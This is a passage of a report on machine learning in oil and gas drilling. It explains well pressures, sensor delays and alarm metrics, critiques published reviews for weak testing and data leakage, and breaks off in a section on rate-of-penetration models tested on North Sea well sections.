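# AI and Predictive Analytics in Oil and Gas Drilling: What the Reviews Show, How Mature the Applications Are and Where Safety Evidence Is Missing

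## How a well is drilled, and the terms used to judge a model

Predictive analytics in drilling uses measurements from oil and gas wells to estimate what a crew cannot observe directly, such as how fast the bit will cut the next stretch of rock or whether gas has begun to enter the hole. Most recent work relies on machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from recorded examples. Much of the interest comes from the cost of drilling and completion (fitting the well out for production), which Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Drilling and Completion*, put at about half the total cost of exploration and development. The other reason for the interest is safety, since the fluids in the rock are flammable and under pressure.

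### The rig and its mud

A rotary rig drills a hole by pressing a bit against the rock and turning it. *The Rotary System*, a Penn State course page, explains that roller-cone bits crush and gouge the rock with toothed cones, while fixed-cutter bits shear it with industrial diamond. Drill collars, which are thick-walled pipes, sit above the bit and press it down with their weight. The drill pipes hang above the collars, often kilometres of them, and the crew screws on more as the hole deepens. A drive at the surface turns the whole string. The rate of penetration is the speed at which the hole deepens, measured in metres or feet per hour.

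Drilling mud circulates in a loop. Pumps draw it from surface tanks and force it down the inside of the pipe and out through nozzles in the bit. It returns up the annulus, the ring-shaped gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole, carrying the rock cuttings. SLB's *The Defining Series* (2011), an introduction from the oilfield service company formerly named Schlumberger, describes how the mud then passes over a vibrating screen, which removes the cuttings, and flows back to the tanks. When the bit wears out, the crew pulls the entire string, changes the bit and runs the string back in, a job known as a round trip.

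A hole in bare rock will not stay open forever, so at intervals the crew lowers steel casing into it and pumps cement between the casing and the rock. Each new casing has to fit through the previous one, so the well narrows as it deepens, which limits how many casings the crew can install.

The blowout preventer sits at the top of the well. Its valves can close around the pipe when fluid starts to enter the well, and in an emergency some of them can cut the pipe and seal the hole. In 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The preventer there was nearly 57 feet (17 m) tall and weighed roughly 400 tons, according to the *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014) by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

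### Who decides

The operating company, usually an oil company, holds the lease and plans the well. It hires a drilling contractor, which owns the rig and employs the crew. The contractor charges a day rate, which according to SLB ranges from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The driller belongs to that crew and controls the hoist, the rotation and the pumps. Specialist service companies provide much of the rest, including many of the measuring tools.

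Some operators also staff a support centre onshore, where technicians watch live data from several wells. The US National Academies' *Industry Overview*, a chapter from a 2016 study of offshore monitoring, describes centres at BP, Chevron and Shell that ran around the clock, with each technician following two or three active wells. The centre advises staff at the well, who keep full responsibility for decisions and need not ask the centre first.

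This division of labour affects model building because no single company owns all the sensors. Subcontractors often own the mud system and the logging tools, and control systems differ from rig to rig. Software that works with one rig's signals may therefore need new connections and new checks on another.

### The pressure window

Rock at depth holds water, oil or gas in its pores, and the pressure of that fluid is the pore pressure. The pressure of the mud must be at least as high, but it must stay below the fracture pressure, which the National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) defines as the pressure at which a fracture forms at the wellbore and spreads outward. The gap between the two pressures is the drilling window, or drilling margin.

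The pressure under a still column of mud is its density times gravity times vertical depth. For mud of 1,200 kg/m³ at 3,000 m:

1,200 kg/m³ × 9.81 m/s² × 3,000 m ≈ 35.3 million pascals, or 35.3 MPa.

If the pore pressure there is 36 MPa, the mud pressure is 0.7 MPa too low, and fluid flows from any permeable rock into the well. This inflow is called a kick, and if nobody contains it, it can grow into a blowout, an uncontrolled release. Mud of about 1,223 kg/m³ would just balance the pore pressure. Suppose the same rock fractures at 38 MPa, which corresponds to a mud density of about 1,291 kg/m³. The window between the two limits is then less than 70 kg/m³ wide. CSB cites an accepted practice of keeping the mud at least half a pound per gallon, or 60 kg/m³, below the fracture limit, which would leave a usable range of only about 8 kg/m³ in this example.

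While the pumps are running, friction in the annulus adds to the pressure at the bottom of the well. Engineers express the total as an equivalent circulating density. If friction adds 1 MPa in the example, the original 1,200 kg/m³ mud exerts 36.3 MPa, which is enough to keep formation fluid out. When the driller stops the pumps to add pipe, the extra pressure disappears and the well can kick.

When heavier mud would break the rock, the crew sets casing over the weak section and then continues drilling with heavier mud. At Macondo the window narrowed near the bottom, and the casing was already too narrow to fit another string inside it. BP stopped at 18,360 feet (about 5,600 m), some 1,300 feet short of the planned depth.

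Lost circulation is the escape of drilling mud into the rock. It costs money, and it is dangerous because a falling mud column can let in a kick. Stuck pipe is drill pipe that the crew can no longer move or turn. This also happened at Macondo, weeks before the blowout. According to the National Academies, the crew severed the string at 12,147 feet (3,700 m), abandoned what lay below and drilled around it. Non-productive time is rig time during which the planned work does not advance, including time lost to these problems. It does not include slow drilling. GA Drilling's *Non-Productive Time (NPT)*, a glossary entry from a drilling-technology company, says it can account for more than 30% of the cost of an operation. That figure describes what is possible, not an average, and the company has a commercial interest.

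### What the instruments record, and when

Surface sensors commonly report once a second. *Do Masked Autoencoders Improve Downhole Prediction?* (Berezowski, Hassanzadeh and Ginde, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on predicting downhole conditions from surface data. Twelve used rotary speed as an input, ten used weight on bit, and ten used mud flow rate.

| Measurement | What it describes | When the crew has it |
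|---|---|---|
| Hook load and weight on bit | Weight hanging from the rig; the part resting on the bit | At once |
| Rotary speed and torque | How fast the string turns and how hard it resists | At once |
| Standpipe pressure | Pressure needed to drive mud round the circuit | Seconds after a change downhole |
| Flow in and flow out | Mud entering and leaving the well | At once, though return flow lags when pumps start or stop |
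| Pit volume | Mud in the surface tanks | Once enough fluid has entered to move the level |
| Mud gas | Gas in the returning mud | After the mud has climbed the well |
| Downhole direction, pressure, vibration | Conditions near the bit | Seconds to minutes later |
| Rock properties | Type and density of the rock | After the sensor, which trails the bit, has reached it |

Every surface reading is an imperfect measure of conditions at the bottom of the well. *Assessing the Potential of Masked Autoencoder Foundation Models in Predicting Downhole Metrics* (2026) defines standpipe pressure as the sum of the friction losses in the pipe, the tools, the bit and the annulus. A change in pressure could therefore come from any of them. Gas readings are delayed because the mud takes time to carry gas up from the bottom. In a 3,000 m hole 216 mm wide with 127 mm pipe, the annulus holds about 72 m³, so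 at a pump rate of 2,000 litres a minute, mud from the bottom takes about 36 minutes to reach the surface.

Old records can have readings much further apart than one second. *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* (2025) used files with readings 4 seconds, 15 seconds or 2 minutes apart, and converted them to an even 4-second series by linear interpolation, which estimates missing values along a straight line between readings. Where the readings were 2 minutes apart, 29 of every 30 values in the new series are estimates.

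Downhole tools collect far more data than they can send to the surface. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the development trends of measurement while drilling (MWD) technology*, report that the tools take 10 to 200 readings a second. Most tools send data as pressure pulses in the mud, typically at 1 to 10 bits a second, though newer systems reach 40. A message is tens to hundreds of bits long. A 200-bit message takes 20 seconds at 10 bits a second and over three minutes at 1 bit a second.

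Mud-pulse data rates fall with depth. Oil & Gas Journal's *Mud-pulse telemetry sees step-change improvement with oscillating shear valves* reports more than 20 bits a second from wells shallower than 20,000 feet (6,100 m), but only a little over 3 from beyond 36,000 feet. Wired drill pipe is orders of magnitude faster, but according to Cai and colleagues, the pipe costs 30 to 50% more. Rock data are also delayed because the logging sensors sit behind the bit. *Real-time data-driven detection of the rock type alteration during a directional drilling* (2019) puts the distance at about 20 m, which means a two-hour delay when drilling at 10 m an hour. A model that performs well on the full record from a tool's memory may therefore depend on data that no crew would have had in time.

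### How a model learns, and how to score it

A supervised model learns from stretches of readings, say ten minutes long, each paired with a label giving the right answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels, after which it can process readings that have no label. A model that predicts drilling speed outputs a number, which is scored by some measure of its error. For a dangerous event, the output is usually a probability, and the system raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. *Forecasting the abnormal events at well drilling with machine learning* (2022), for example, used surface records from a Russian oilfield with labels for six kinds of accident, including stuck pipe, mud loss and broken pipe.

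Good labels are scarce because serious events are rare and downhole measurements are expensive. Li and colleagues list learning from few examples and transferring models to new conditions among the field's research frontiers.

Three figures describe an alarm:

- Recall is the share of real events that the model flags.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real.
- The false alarm rate, in its strict sense, is the share of uneventful periods in which it raises an alarm anyway.

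Because kicks are rare, a model can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Suppose that ten of 10,000 ten-minute periods, or about 69 days of drilling, contain a kick. A model with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate detects nine of the ten. It also raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision is roughly 8% and the crew gets about three false alarms every two days. Its accuracy, the share of all periods it classifies correctly, is 99%, which is lower than the 99.9% for a model that never raises an alarm.

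Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, so a model can be made to look good on either measure alone. Some writers use "false alarm rate" for the share of alarms that are false, and others use it for a count per day. The review *Technological Transformation and Recent Advances in Early Kick Detection During Drilling Operations* (2026) gives a rate of 30 to 50% for fixed alarm thresholds in complex wells. That would be a nuisance if it is a share of alarms, but under the strict definition it would mean 3,000 to 5,000 false alarms in the example above. None of these measures accounts for timing, so an alarm that sounds after the driller has already noticed the kick still counts towards recall.

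### Advice and control

The National Academies use the word "automation" both for software that alerts people and for software that controls equipment through feedback. It is better to separate the two when judging risk, because they differ in the chance somebody has to catch an error before the machinery moves. With an advisory system, a person decides and acts, whereas automated drilling control operates the machinery within set limits while the driller supervises. Both may use the same model. For example, a program that estimates the best weight on bit can display the number or apply it. Participants at a 2015 workshop cited by the National Academies reported that no mobile offshore rig had any process under automated control from shore.

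### Grades of evidence

A model's score means little unless you know what data it was tested on. The types of test data below are ordered from least to most realistic. This ordering is specific to this report and is not an industry standard.

| Test | What is new to the model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Same-well test | Other moments from the wells used in training | Whether it works on any other well |
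| Held-out well test | Wells that supplied no data for building or tuning it | Whether it works in other rock, with other rigs |
| Test in another field | Different geology, and often different equipment | Whether it works live, with faulty data and people reacting to it |
| Prospective field trial | Live operations, with model and success criteria fixed beforehand | Rare events that did not occur during the trial |

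The experiment by Berezowski and colleagues shows how weak a same-well test can be. They cut the records of two geothermal wells in Utah into ten-minute windows starting one second apart, shuffled them, kept a random fifth, and set aside 20% of those for testing. They call the test set held out, as is common, but neighbouring windows share 599 of their 600 seconds, so most test windows had a near-copy in the training data. They also picked the best of 72 versions of their model by its score on that same test set. The resulting error, about 2% of the range of the predicted quantity, measures how well the model fills gaps in the records of those two wells and doesn't indicate how well it would work on a third.

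Independent validation is a test designed, run and reported by people who neither built nor sell the system. It does not belong at the top of the table, because an independent test is not necessarily realistic. For example, a university with no stake in the system can run a same-well test on old data, which is less realistic than a vendor's demanding live trial of its own product. A reader needs to know both how realistic the test was and who ran it.

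Companies also often describe maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), which places a technology on a scale from basic idea through prototype to proven use. NASA's scale runs from 1 to 9, and the American Petroleum Institute's scale for subsea equipment runs from 0 to 7. Level 7 on NASA's scale is a prototype demonstrated in its operating environment, while level 7 on the petroleum scale is equipment with a record in the field, so "TRL 7" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. Both scales were developed around hardware, which changes little after its trial, whereas a developer can retrain a model a week later. A TRL is a summary and does not replace technology qualification, the documented process of showing that a technology meets its requirements under its conditions of use.

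## What the published reviews cover and how they were made

Most readers will rely on review articles rather than open the original studies to find out what kind of test produced a score. At least five reviews of AI in drilling or the wider oil and gas industry came out between the start of 2025 and June 2026. How far a reader can trust a review depends on how its papers were found and whether their quality was assessed.

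### Ways of reviewing a literature

A narrative review describes the papers its authors consider important. This is a good way to introduce a subject, but another team might choose different papers, and readers cannot see what the authors left out. A bibliometric study counts items in database records, such as papers per year or keywords that occur together. Software does most of the counting, and nobody has to read the papers.

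A systematic review begins with a protocol, a written plan that fixes the question, databases, search terms and rules for including a paper. The reviewers then appraise the quality of each study against set criteria and give weak studies less weight. In drilling, they would check whether the test wells were separate from the training wells, who labelled the events, and whether the team chose its alarm threshold before seeing the test data. In a systematic mapping study, reviewers use the same kind of documented search but sort the papers, for instance by input or method, without appraising their quality.

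Authors in this field use the word "systematic" loosely. *A systematic review of data science and machine learning applications* (Tariq, Aljawad and colleagues, 2021) names no databases, search terms or number of papers in its introduction, and moves directly to the problems of applying AI. Despite its title, it reads as a narrative review. It is influential, with 143 citations in Scopus according to its university's record.

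### What reviewers claimed in 2015

Optimism about AI in drilling predates the current methods. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Drilling System Design and Operations*, Bello, Holzmann and colleagues (2015) summarised work from 1994 to 2014 in a table of 18 entries, 15 of which used neural networks. They called the overall results "highly encouraging" and wrote that tools developed after 2011 could accurately forecast the risk of stuck pipe both during planning and in real time. They also expected AI to replace "the repeatedly erroneous human factor" in choosing settings such as weight on bit and rotary speed.

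One of the 18 entries is a tool that recommended how to clean out shallow wells in loose sand. It used a database of nearly 5,000 wells, which took almost three years to build. In early trials on past cases, its suggestions matched what experts had done about 80% of the time, but this doesn't show whether either choice was the best one. The developers were still revising the tool, and no operator yet used it for important decisions.

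### Later reviews of drilling and of the industry

Two later reviews concentrate on drilling. In their narrative review, Li and colleagues divide the subject into seven uses, from predicting the rate of penetration (drilling speed) to optimising the whole operation, and cite about 160 works without explaining how they found them. Twenty of the references concern predicting or optimising the rate of penetration, and 19 concern predicting or diagnosing drilling risks. They found that most research on risk dealt with early warning and diagnosis during drilling, while work on predicting risks and grading their severity was still in progress. The article's Chinese abstract, *智能钻完井技术研究综述* (2022), says that research on intelligent drilling is still at an early stage, a statement missing from the English abstract.

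Davoodi, Al-Shargabi and colleagues (2025) combine a narrative review with a bibliometric one in *Advancement of artificial intelligence applications in hydrocarbon well drilling technology*. They cover models for mud properties, hole cleaning, drilling speed, well path, bit wear, borehole stability and fault diagnosis, and include real-world cases and guidance on choosing an algorithm. In the abstract, they call implementation "a significant obstacle" because of the difficulties of working in real time.

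Other reviews cover the whole industry or another part of it. In *Machine Learning in Oil and Gas Exploration*, Lawal, Yang and colleagues (2024) cover exploration rather than drilling, but they document their method better than most. They searched IEEE Xplore, ScienceDirect and Google Scholar with listed keywords and selected 128 papers using stated inclusion criteria. They also write that they evaluated each study's quality, but their method section contains no scoring scale. For *An In-Depth Review of Predictive Methods for Oil and Gas Applications*, Yusoff, Sallehud-din and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers up to December 2022. Their article appeared in August 2024, so the search did not cover the 20 months before publication.

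In *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Efficiency and Sustainability*, Alameedy, Abdul-Majeed and colleagues (2025) review the use of AI in the Middle East, focusing on predictive maintenance, emission monitoring and digital transformation. They find that adoption varies across the region and that Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar lead. They call their approach systematic, but they do not mention a protocol, the number of papers or any appraisal of quality in the abstract.

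Only one of these reviews, Taheri and Azimi's *The Next Generation of Safety* (June 2026), has safety as its main subject. Taheri and Azimi combine what they call a systematic literature review with conceptual analysis, drawing on research papers, industry reports and regulations. They see "unprecedented opportunities" in AI but conclude that its effectiveness depends on overcoming technical, organisational and ethical problems. They recommend adopting it in phases and continuously evaluating safety measures. Their 39 references include standard books on industrial accidents and papers on recruitment, helicopter maintenance and helmet detection, but none of the titles mentions a model that predicts kicks, stuck pipe or any other drilling hazard. The review therefore offers little evidence on whether drilling models make wells safer, though it may help a company plan how to introduce AI.

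### The review of 11,000 articles

*Artificial Intelligence in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2025), in the journal *Applied Sciences*, covers 142 articles on drilling and production in its bibliometric section and discusses about a dozen studies individually. It describes only one of those, a paper on drilling speed, as being about drilling. The paper has been reported as a review of more than 11,000 articles from Scopus and OnePetro, a library of petroleum engineering papers, which is misleading. It found 11,296 records through a keyword search of Scopus alone and used software to map which terms occur together in them. It then used the resulting terms to search OnePetro.

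The article includes its Scopus search string, which lets others check it. The string contains no word for drilling, and it accepts "knowledge discovery" as an alternative to "oil" and "gas", so it could match a data-mining paper from an unrelated industry. Some of the article's citations also appear not to support the sentences they follow. The article cites "Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Education" for the statement that AI is increasingly relevant to optimising drilling paths, and a paper on correcting errors in flow measurement for a statement about reducing human error and improving safety offshore.

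### The reviews side by side

The last review in the comparison is *Assessing the Potential of Masked Autoencoder Foundation Models in Predicting Downhole Metrics*, the mapping study of 13 papers mentioned earlier. A dash means the abstract or the authors' description of their method gives no information on the point.

| Review and kind | Scope and years | Papers | Search | Quality appraised | Type of test recorded | Safety |
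|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues: narrative | Drilling, 1994–2014 | 18 in summary table | – | – | – | Expects fewer and better-managed incidents |
| Tariq and colleagues: narrative, titled systematic | Whole industry | – | – | – | No; tables list accuracy | Opaque models ill-suited to critical systems |
| Li and colleagues: narrative | Drilling and completion | About 160 references | – | – | Occasional remarks on field use | One of seven uses is risk control |
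| Lawal and colleagues: systematic search, narrative synthesis | Exploration | 128 | Three databases, listed keywords | Yes, by the authors' account; no scale | Evaluation methods considered | – |
| Yusoff and colleagues: described as systematic | Prediction across the industry, to 2022 | – | Scopus, Web of Science | – | – | – |
| Davoodi and colleagues: narrative and bibliometric | Drilling | – | – | – | Includes real-world cases | Covers borehole stability and faults |
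| *Artificial Intelligence in the Oil and Gas Industry*: bibliometric and narrative | Whole industry, 2010–2024 | 11,296 records; 142 articles analysed | Scopus string printed; OnePetro keywords | No | No | Claims AI can prevent accidents |
| Alameedy and colleagues: described as systematic | Middle East | – | – | – | – | – |
| Taheri and Azimi: described as systematic, with conceptual analysis | Safety across the industry | 39 references | – | – | – | Main subject |
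| *Assessing the Potential of Masked Autoencoder Foundation Models in Predicting Downhole Metrics*: mapping | Downhole prediction, 2015–2025 | 13 of 20 hits | Full string printed | No, by design | No | – |

On this evidence, none of the ten reviews documents both a protocol and a scored quality appraisal. The review by Lawal and colleagues comes closest, but it covers exploration.

### Accuracy on old data and performance in the field

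The abstracts and method descriptions include no count of how many models passed a held-out well test, how many worked in another field, or how many went through a prospective field trial, which are the figures a drilling company would most want. Some reviews do mention field use. Davoodi and colleagues include real-world cases, and Li and colleagues note that models for designing hydraulic fracturing, which are roughly 70 to 80% accurate, have few field applications because the data are poor and scarce. But these remarks don't show which of the other scores come from old records.

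The tables on drilling mud and cementing in the review by Tariq and colleagues list each method's inputs, output and accuracy, but not how it was tested. The text has the same gap. It describes a study that used 1,120 cases from 385 wells, about three per well, to train and validate models of how severe a loss of mud would be. It gives a correlation above 0.91 for the better model but does not explain how the researchers divided the cases. If they shuffled them and set aside a fifth for testing, a test case from a well with three cases would have a 96% chance of sharing that well with at least one training case. The same correlation would be much stronger evidence that the model works on new wells if the researchers had kept all the cases from each well together when dividing them.

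Without rules for inclusion, a table can also include studies that have little to do with wells. In the same review, at least four of the ten entries in the table on oil-well cementing are about concrete, including one on concrete with recycled aggregate.

The 2025 article with the 11,296 records goes further and infers safety benefits from model accuracy. It cites a model that detected pipeline corrosion with over 94% accuracy, another that predicted corrosion rates with a small error, and pump-fault models with F1 scores above 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall). It concludes that AI has shown replicable performance with "real impacts on safety, reliability, and operational efficiency". None of those figures measures an impact. Showing one would require comparing accidents or pump failures with and without the model, and allowing for other changes over the same period.

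Bello and colleagues had already blurred the same distinction in 2015, when they described results as encouraging "whether in modelled comparisons or in test field trials". A model that does well on past data may be worth a field trial, but the trial can still fail for reasons the past data don't show, such as sensor drift or a crew switching off the alarm.

### What a count of papers can tell

According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Oil and Gas Industry*, publications grew by about 15% a year on average between 2015 and 2024. At that rate, yearly output would be about three and a half times as high in 2024 as in 2015. This is reasonable evidence that researchers have become more interested, but much weaker evidence of how many rigs use the software. The count includes papers on archived data even if no driller ever sees the model, and it misses commercial systems used on many rigs if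 their owners do not publish.

The 13 papers in the mapping study do not all represent separate systems. Two have the same first author, the same six surface inputs and the same target, which is drill string vibration during horizontal drilling, but they use different algorithms.

The number of documents found also depends heavily on the search terms, so no single total shows the size of the field. RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, describes a Scopus study in which queries combining terms such as "machine learning" and "forecasting" returned 663 documents, and narrower queries with the word "asset" returned 61. The mapping study's still narrower search returned 20.

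A bibliometric database does not contain the data needed to estimate deployment, which are the number of rigs with the software installed, the hours it ran, how often crews followed its advice, and how many companies tried it and gave it up.

### Where bias enters

Company staff write a good deal of the literature. Four of the 13 papers in the mapping study have a first or last author at a company, and one of the four, from Schlumberger, has both. The review by Yusoff and colleagues has five authors, two of whom work for PETRONAS Research, part of Malaysia's national oil company. Company authors have a reason to present their employer's technology favourably, but they are not necessarily less careful, and they have access to rigs and records that universities lack.

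The cement quality section of the review by Li and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to detect any such effect. The highest accuracy, 99.4%, comes from a study at ADNOC Onshore, an Abu Dhabi oil producer. Another team reported 88.9% for judging whether the cement sealed the well and 51.6% for judging how well it had bonded. The tasks and data differ, so the gap could have several causes, and the review does not describe the tests in enough detail to identify which causes apply.

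University authors also have interests. The review by Tariq and colleagues has nine authors, all of whom worked at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, and it covers some of their own research. For example, it reports very good predictions from a 2015 study of well productivity led by Alarifi, the review's corresponding author. Four of the 13 papers in the mapping study also have authors from that university, so the two reviews are less independent of each other than they may seem.

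Conference papers form another large part of the evidence. About 40% of the articles selected for the 2025 bibliometric study came from Society of Petroleum Engineers events. The proportion varies by topic. In the review by Li and colleagues, 14 of the 15 references on rock properties and drill bits are conference papers, compared with 3 of the 20 on drilling speed. Organisers of industry conferences often choose papers from an abstract, so reviewers may never have checked the full text. Excluding conference papers would remove some weak studies, but also many of the reports that engineers write about their own wells.

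Confidentiality limits what reviewers can check. *Intelligent Petroleum Engineering* (Mirza, Ghoroori and Chen, 2022) explains that data are often held in separate departments, and that the models built on them are either unavailable or closed to outsiders because companies want to protect their competitive position. It describes the problem as especially common in academic settings. Without access to the model and its data, a reviewer can repeat the reported accuracy but cannot rerun the model or examine the wells where its predictions were wrong.

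Failures are even harder to find. According to the mapping study, papers tended to concentrate on the strengths of their methods and gave few weaknesses to analyse. If ten operators try a new kick alarm and only the three with good results publish, even a reviewer with a perfect protocol will find three successes and no failures. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they begin, so that a missing result is at least visible. None of the reviews compared here describes a similar register for drilling models.

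The mapping study, the 2025 bibliometric study and the review by Lawal and colleagues also excluded papers that were not in English, although Chinese universities and companies do much of the research.

### The gaps that reviewers report

Reviewers are often frank about the state of the field. Mirza and colleagues concluded that most of the research was either not practical enough for real fields or limited to one problem and impossible to generalise. Their article is a short perspective and gives no count to support "most", but their explanation is persuasive. They argue that machine learning succeeds fastest where the setting is simple, data are easy to obtain and decisions cost little, and that most uses in the petroleum industry meet none of these conditions.

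Reviewers repeatedly describe the difficulty of applying a model to new conditions. In 2015, Bello and colleagues noted concerns about whether neural networks could cope with situations poorly represented in their training data. In 2021, Tariq and colleagues wrote that models trained on one field were usually less reliable on another, and they recommended using a model only when the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones. This precaution is sensible, but it would not catch a well whose readings fall within that range while the rock behaves differently. Tariq and colleagues also argued that opaque models had seen little adoption in critical systems because the operators of those systems tolerate no errors.

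The most serious shortage for safety is of reliable records of drilling accidents, which Li and colleagues say are few even though the industry has plenty of drilling data. They also call for better estimates of uncertainty. Yusoff and colleagues list the main challenges as getting accurate data, finding suitable algorithms and fitting models into existing work routines. Reviews list testing as a challenge less often. *Integrity assessment of corroded oil and gas pipelines using machine learning* (2022), a review about pipes, does include validation among the field's shortcomings, along with data availability and accuracy.

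### The case for only mapping the methods

With material this uneven, there is a reasonable case for not ranking the models at all. The mapping study leaves out accuracy because the 13 papers used different error measures, predicted quantities in different units and worked with data of different spread. Errors in mud density and vibration, for example, have no common scale. Even comparing models on the same measure can mislead, because a quantity that hardly changes in a well is easier to predict. The study also leaves out strengths and weaknesses because judging them requires interpretation, which another team might not reproduce.

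Readers can repeat the search, which combined four groups of terms, for drilling data, downhole quantities, prediction and machine learning. A paper had to match all four. Sorting the papers also showed how few methods were reused, which a ranking would have hidden. In their follow-up paper, Berezowski and colleagues counted 21 methods across the 13 papers, only three of which appeared in more than one. The other 18 were each tried once, so nobody can yet tell whether a good score reflects the method or the well.

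The mapping study's search terms for downhole quantities included pressure and vibration but not kicks or stuck pipe, so its 13 papers are a sample of only one part of the field. Its summary of inputs also seems to contain a copying error. It gives the same eight inputs, in the same order, for a paper on detecting drilling events and another on predicting the rate of penetration, so the rate of penetration appears as an input to its own prediction. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because they were looking for a new use for masked autoencoders, models that learn by filling in hidden stretches of data. They found no earlier use of these models in drilling and then tested one themselves.

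The table of 13 papers could have had two more columns, one showing whether any test well also supplied training data and the other whether the model ever ran during live drilling. Both are factual questions about how each team tested its model, so the argument about interpretation does not rule out recording the answers or marking the papers that lack them.

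## Predicting drilling speed, and why a high score can mislead

Both missing facts, whether a test well also supplied training data and whether the model ever ran live, matter a great deal for models of drilling speed. Researchers have published more than a hundred of these models, many with excellent reported scores. The subject attracts researchers partly because rigs already record the speed for every metre drilled, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

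### From settings to a predicted speed

A rate-of-penetration model predicts drilling speed, in metres per hour, from the settings the driller controls, mainly weight on bit, rotary speed and mud flow. It usually also uses readings such as torque and standpipe pressure and, where available, rock properties. *A systematic review of machine learning modeling processes and applications* (Li, Li and Xie, 2024) found at least 59 different inputs in the literature. The average model used six technical inputs and two geological ones, and the most common geological inputs were the rock's compressive strength and pore pressure gradient.

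Engineers had equations for drilling speed long before machine learning. One of the simplest is the Bingham model from the 1960s:

R = K × N × (W / D)^a

Here R is the drilling speed, N the rotary speed, W the weight on bit and D the bit diameter. The engineer fits the constants K and a to recent drilling, and K accounts for everything the equation leaves out, including the rock. Suppose that a is 1.2 and the hole is deepening at 20 m/h. Increasing the weight by a quarter raises the predicted speed to 20 × 1.25^1.2, or about 26 m/h, while increasing the rotary speed by a quarter raises it to 25 m/h. On a real rig, extra weight eventually stops helping because the bit can no longer clear its cuttings, but the equation doesn't include this limit. Ambrus, Pacis and colleagues (2025) also note in *Exploration of Training Strategies for a Quantile Regression Deep Neural Network* that such models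 need frequent recalibration as rock strength, bit wear and vibration change.

Machine learning replaces the fixed formula with a flexible function. A neural network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds them up, passes the sums through a curve and combines the results. Training adjusts the weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the data by simple thresholds, such as whether the weight on bit exceeds 80 kilonewtons. Both can reproduce the point where more weight on bit stops increasing drilling speed, provided the training data include it.

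An optimiser turns a prediction into advice by holding the rock and depth constant, trying many combinations of weight, rotary speed and flow, and recommending the one with the highest predicted drilling speed. Most research stops before this step. In a sample of 79 papers, Li, Li and Xie found 43 that used an optimisation algorithm, but about 69% of the uses were to tune the model's own structure and only 27% were to search for better drilling settings.

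### What the 2024 review found

About half of the models that Li, Li and Xie counted were neural networks, and about a quarter used support vector regression, an older method for fitting curves. An earlier review, *Applications and theoretical perspectives of artificial intelligence in the rate of penetration* (Ossai and Duru, 2022), had put neural networks at over 92%. The newer trend is towards ensembles, which combine several models, as a random forest does, and which appeared in 11 of the 25 papers from 2021 and 2022.

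Most of the datasets were small. More than 70% of researchers used 10,000 samples or fewer, and the most common range was 1,000 to 10,000, with a median of 3,250. At one sample a second, 3,250 samples would cover less than an hour of drilling, though many datasets have samples spaced by depth instead of time. The largest dataset had 1,964,436 samples, collected over decades in four regions.

Li, Li and Xie compared accuracy by R², the fraction by which a model reduces total squared error compared with always guessing the average. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Single algorithms averaged 0.81, ensembles 0.91 and conventional equations about 0.4. The averages use R² values as reported, because none of the more than 110 papers reviewed supplied its original data.

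In a more recent comparison, *Data-driven prediction of rate of penetration (ROP) in drilling operations*, Huang, Hamzah and colleagues tested several algorithms on records from southeast Iraq and judged the random forest best. Such rankings depend on how the models were tested, and Li, Li and Xie criticize the usual tests. Early in their review, they call the reported performance "convincing" and say it should carry over to most areas, because the data come from most of the world's drilling regions. Later they explain that most models have passed only the two weakest kinds of test. The later passage is the better guide, because the success of different models in different regions doesn't show that any one model would work in all of them.

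### Neighbouring samples

Among 92 papers that reported how they divided their data, the most common split was 70% for training and 30% for testing, followed by 80% and 20%. If a researcher splits the data 80/20 at random, each test sample in the interior of the record has two neighbours, and each neighbour has a 20% chance of also being in the test set. Both are in the test set only 4% of the time (0.2²), so 96% of interior test samples have at least one neighbour in the training data. For a random 70/30 split, the figure is 91%.

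Neighbouring samples matter because drilling speed usually changes little between them. In an invented example, adjacent speeds have a correlation of 0.98, and a crude model copies the speed from the nearest training depth. Its R² is 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96, although it contains no information about weight, rotation or rock. For a new well, the model copies the speed recorded at the same depth in an old one. If the two wells have the same average and spread of speeds, but the correlation at equal depths is only 0.3, R² falls to 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

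The way researchers divided the data may also explain some of the gap between the equations' score of 0.4 and machine learning's 0.91. A large random forest can come close to memorising the neighbours of thousands of test samples, which a formula with two constants cannot do.

Li, Li and Xie describe three tests that are stricter than a random split of the data: testing on whole depth intervals from each well, on a held-out well, or on a well from a different area. Most published models had been tested only on a random split or on depth intervals, and they call this the main reason for the models' limited use. They average scores by algorithm, not by type of test, so the averages do not show how far scores fall when the same model is tested on a new well instead of a random split.

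Other fields have measured such a drop. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes a dataset that included relatives. Performance was higher when members of the same family appeared in both the training and test data than when the researchers kept each family together. Samples from one well resemble each other much as relatives do.

### What happens on a whole new section

The study by Ambrus and colleagues gives a more realistic picture of accuracy. The team came from the research institute NORCE, the University of Stavanger, the service company Halliburton and the oil company Aker BP. They warned against splitting the data randomly and tested their neural network on complete sections, mostly kilometres long, of a branching well in the Alvheim field in the North Sea. The network used the last 100 readings, taken about once a second, to predict drilling speed over the next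 100.

The study tested three sources of training data: other branches of the same well, those same branches with a separate model for each rock formation, and other wells within 10 km. The errors below are averages, given as percentages of the true drilling speed.

| Training data | 16-inch test section | 12¼-inch test section | Two 9½-inch test sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other branches, same hole size | 31.3% | 43.8% | 32.4% and 56.7% |
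| Other branches, one model per formation | 27.3% | 30.3% | Only one formation |
| Nearby wells, best combination | 37.1% | 31.1% | 28.7% and 32.2% |

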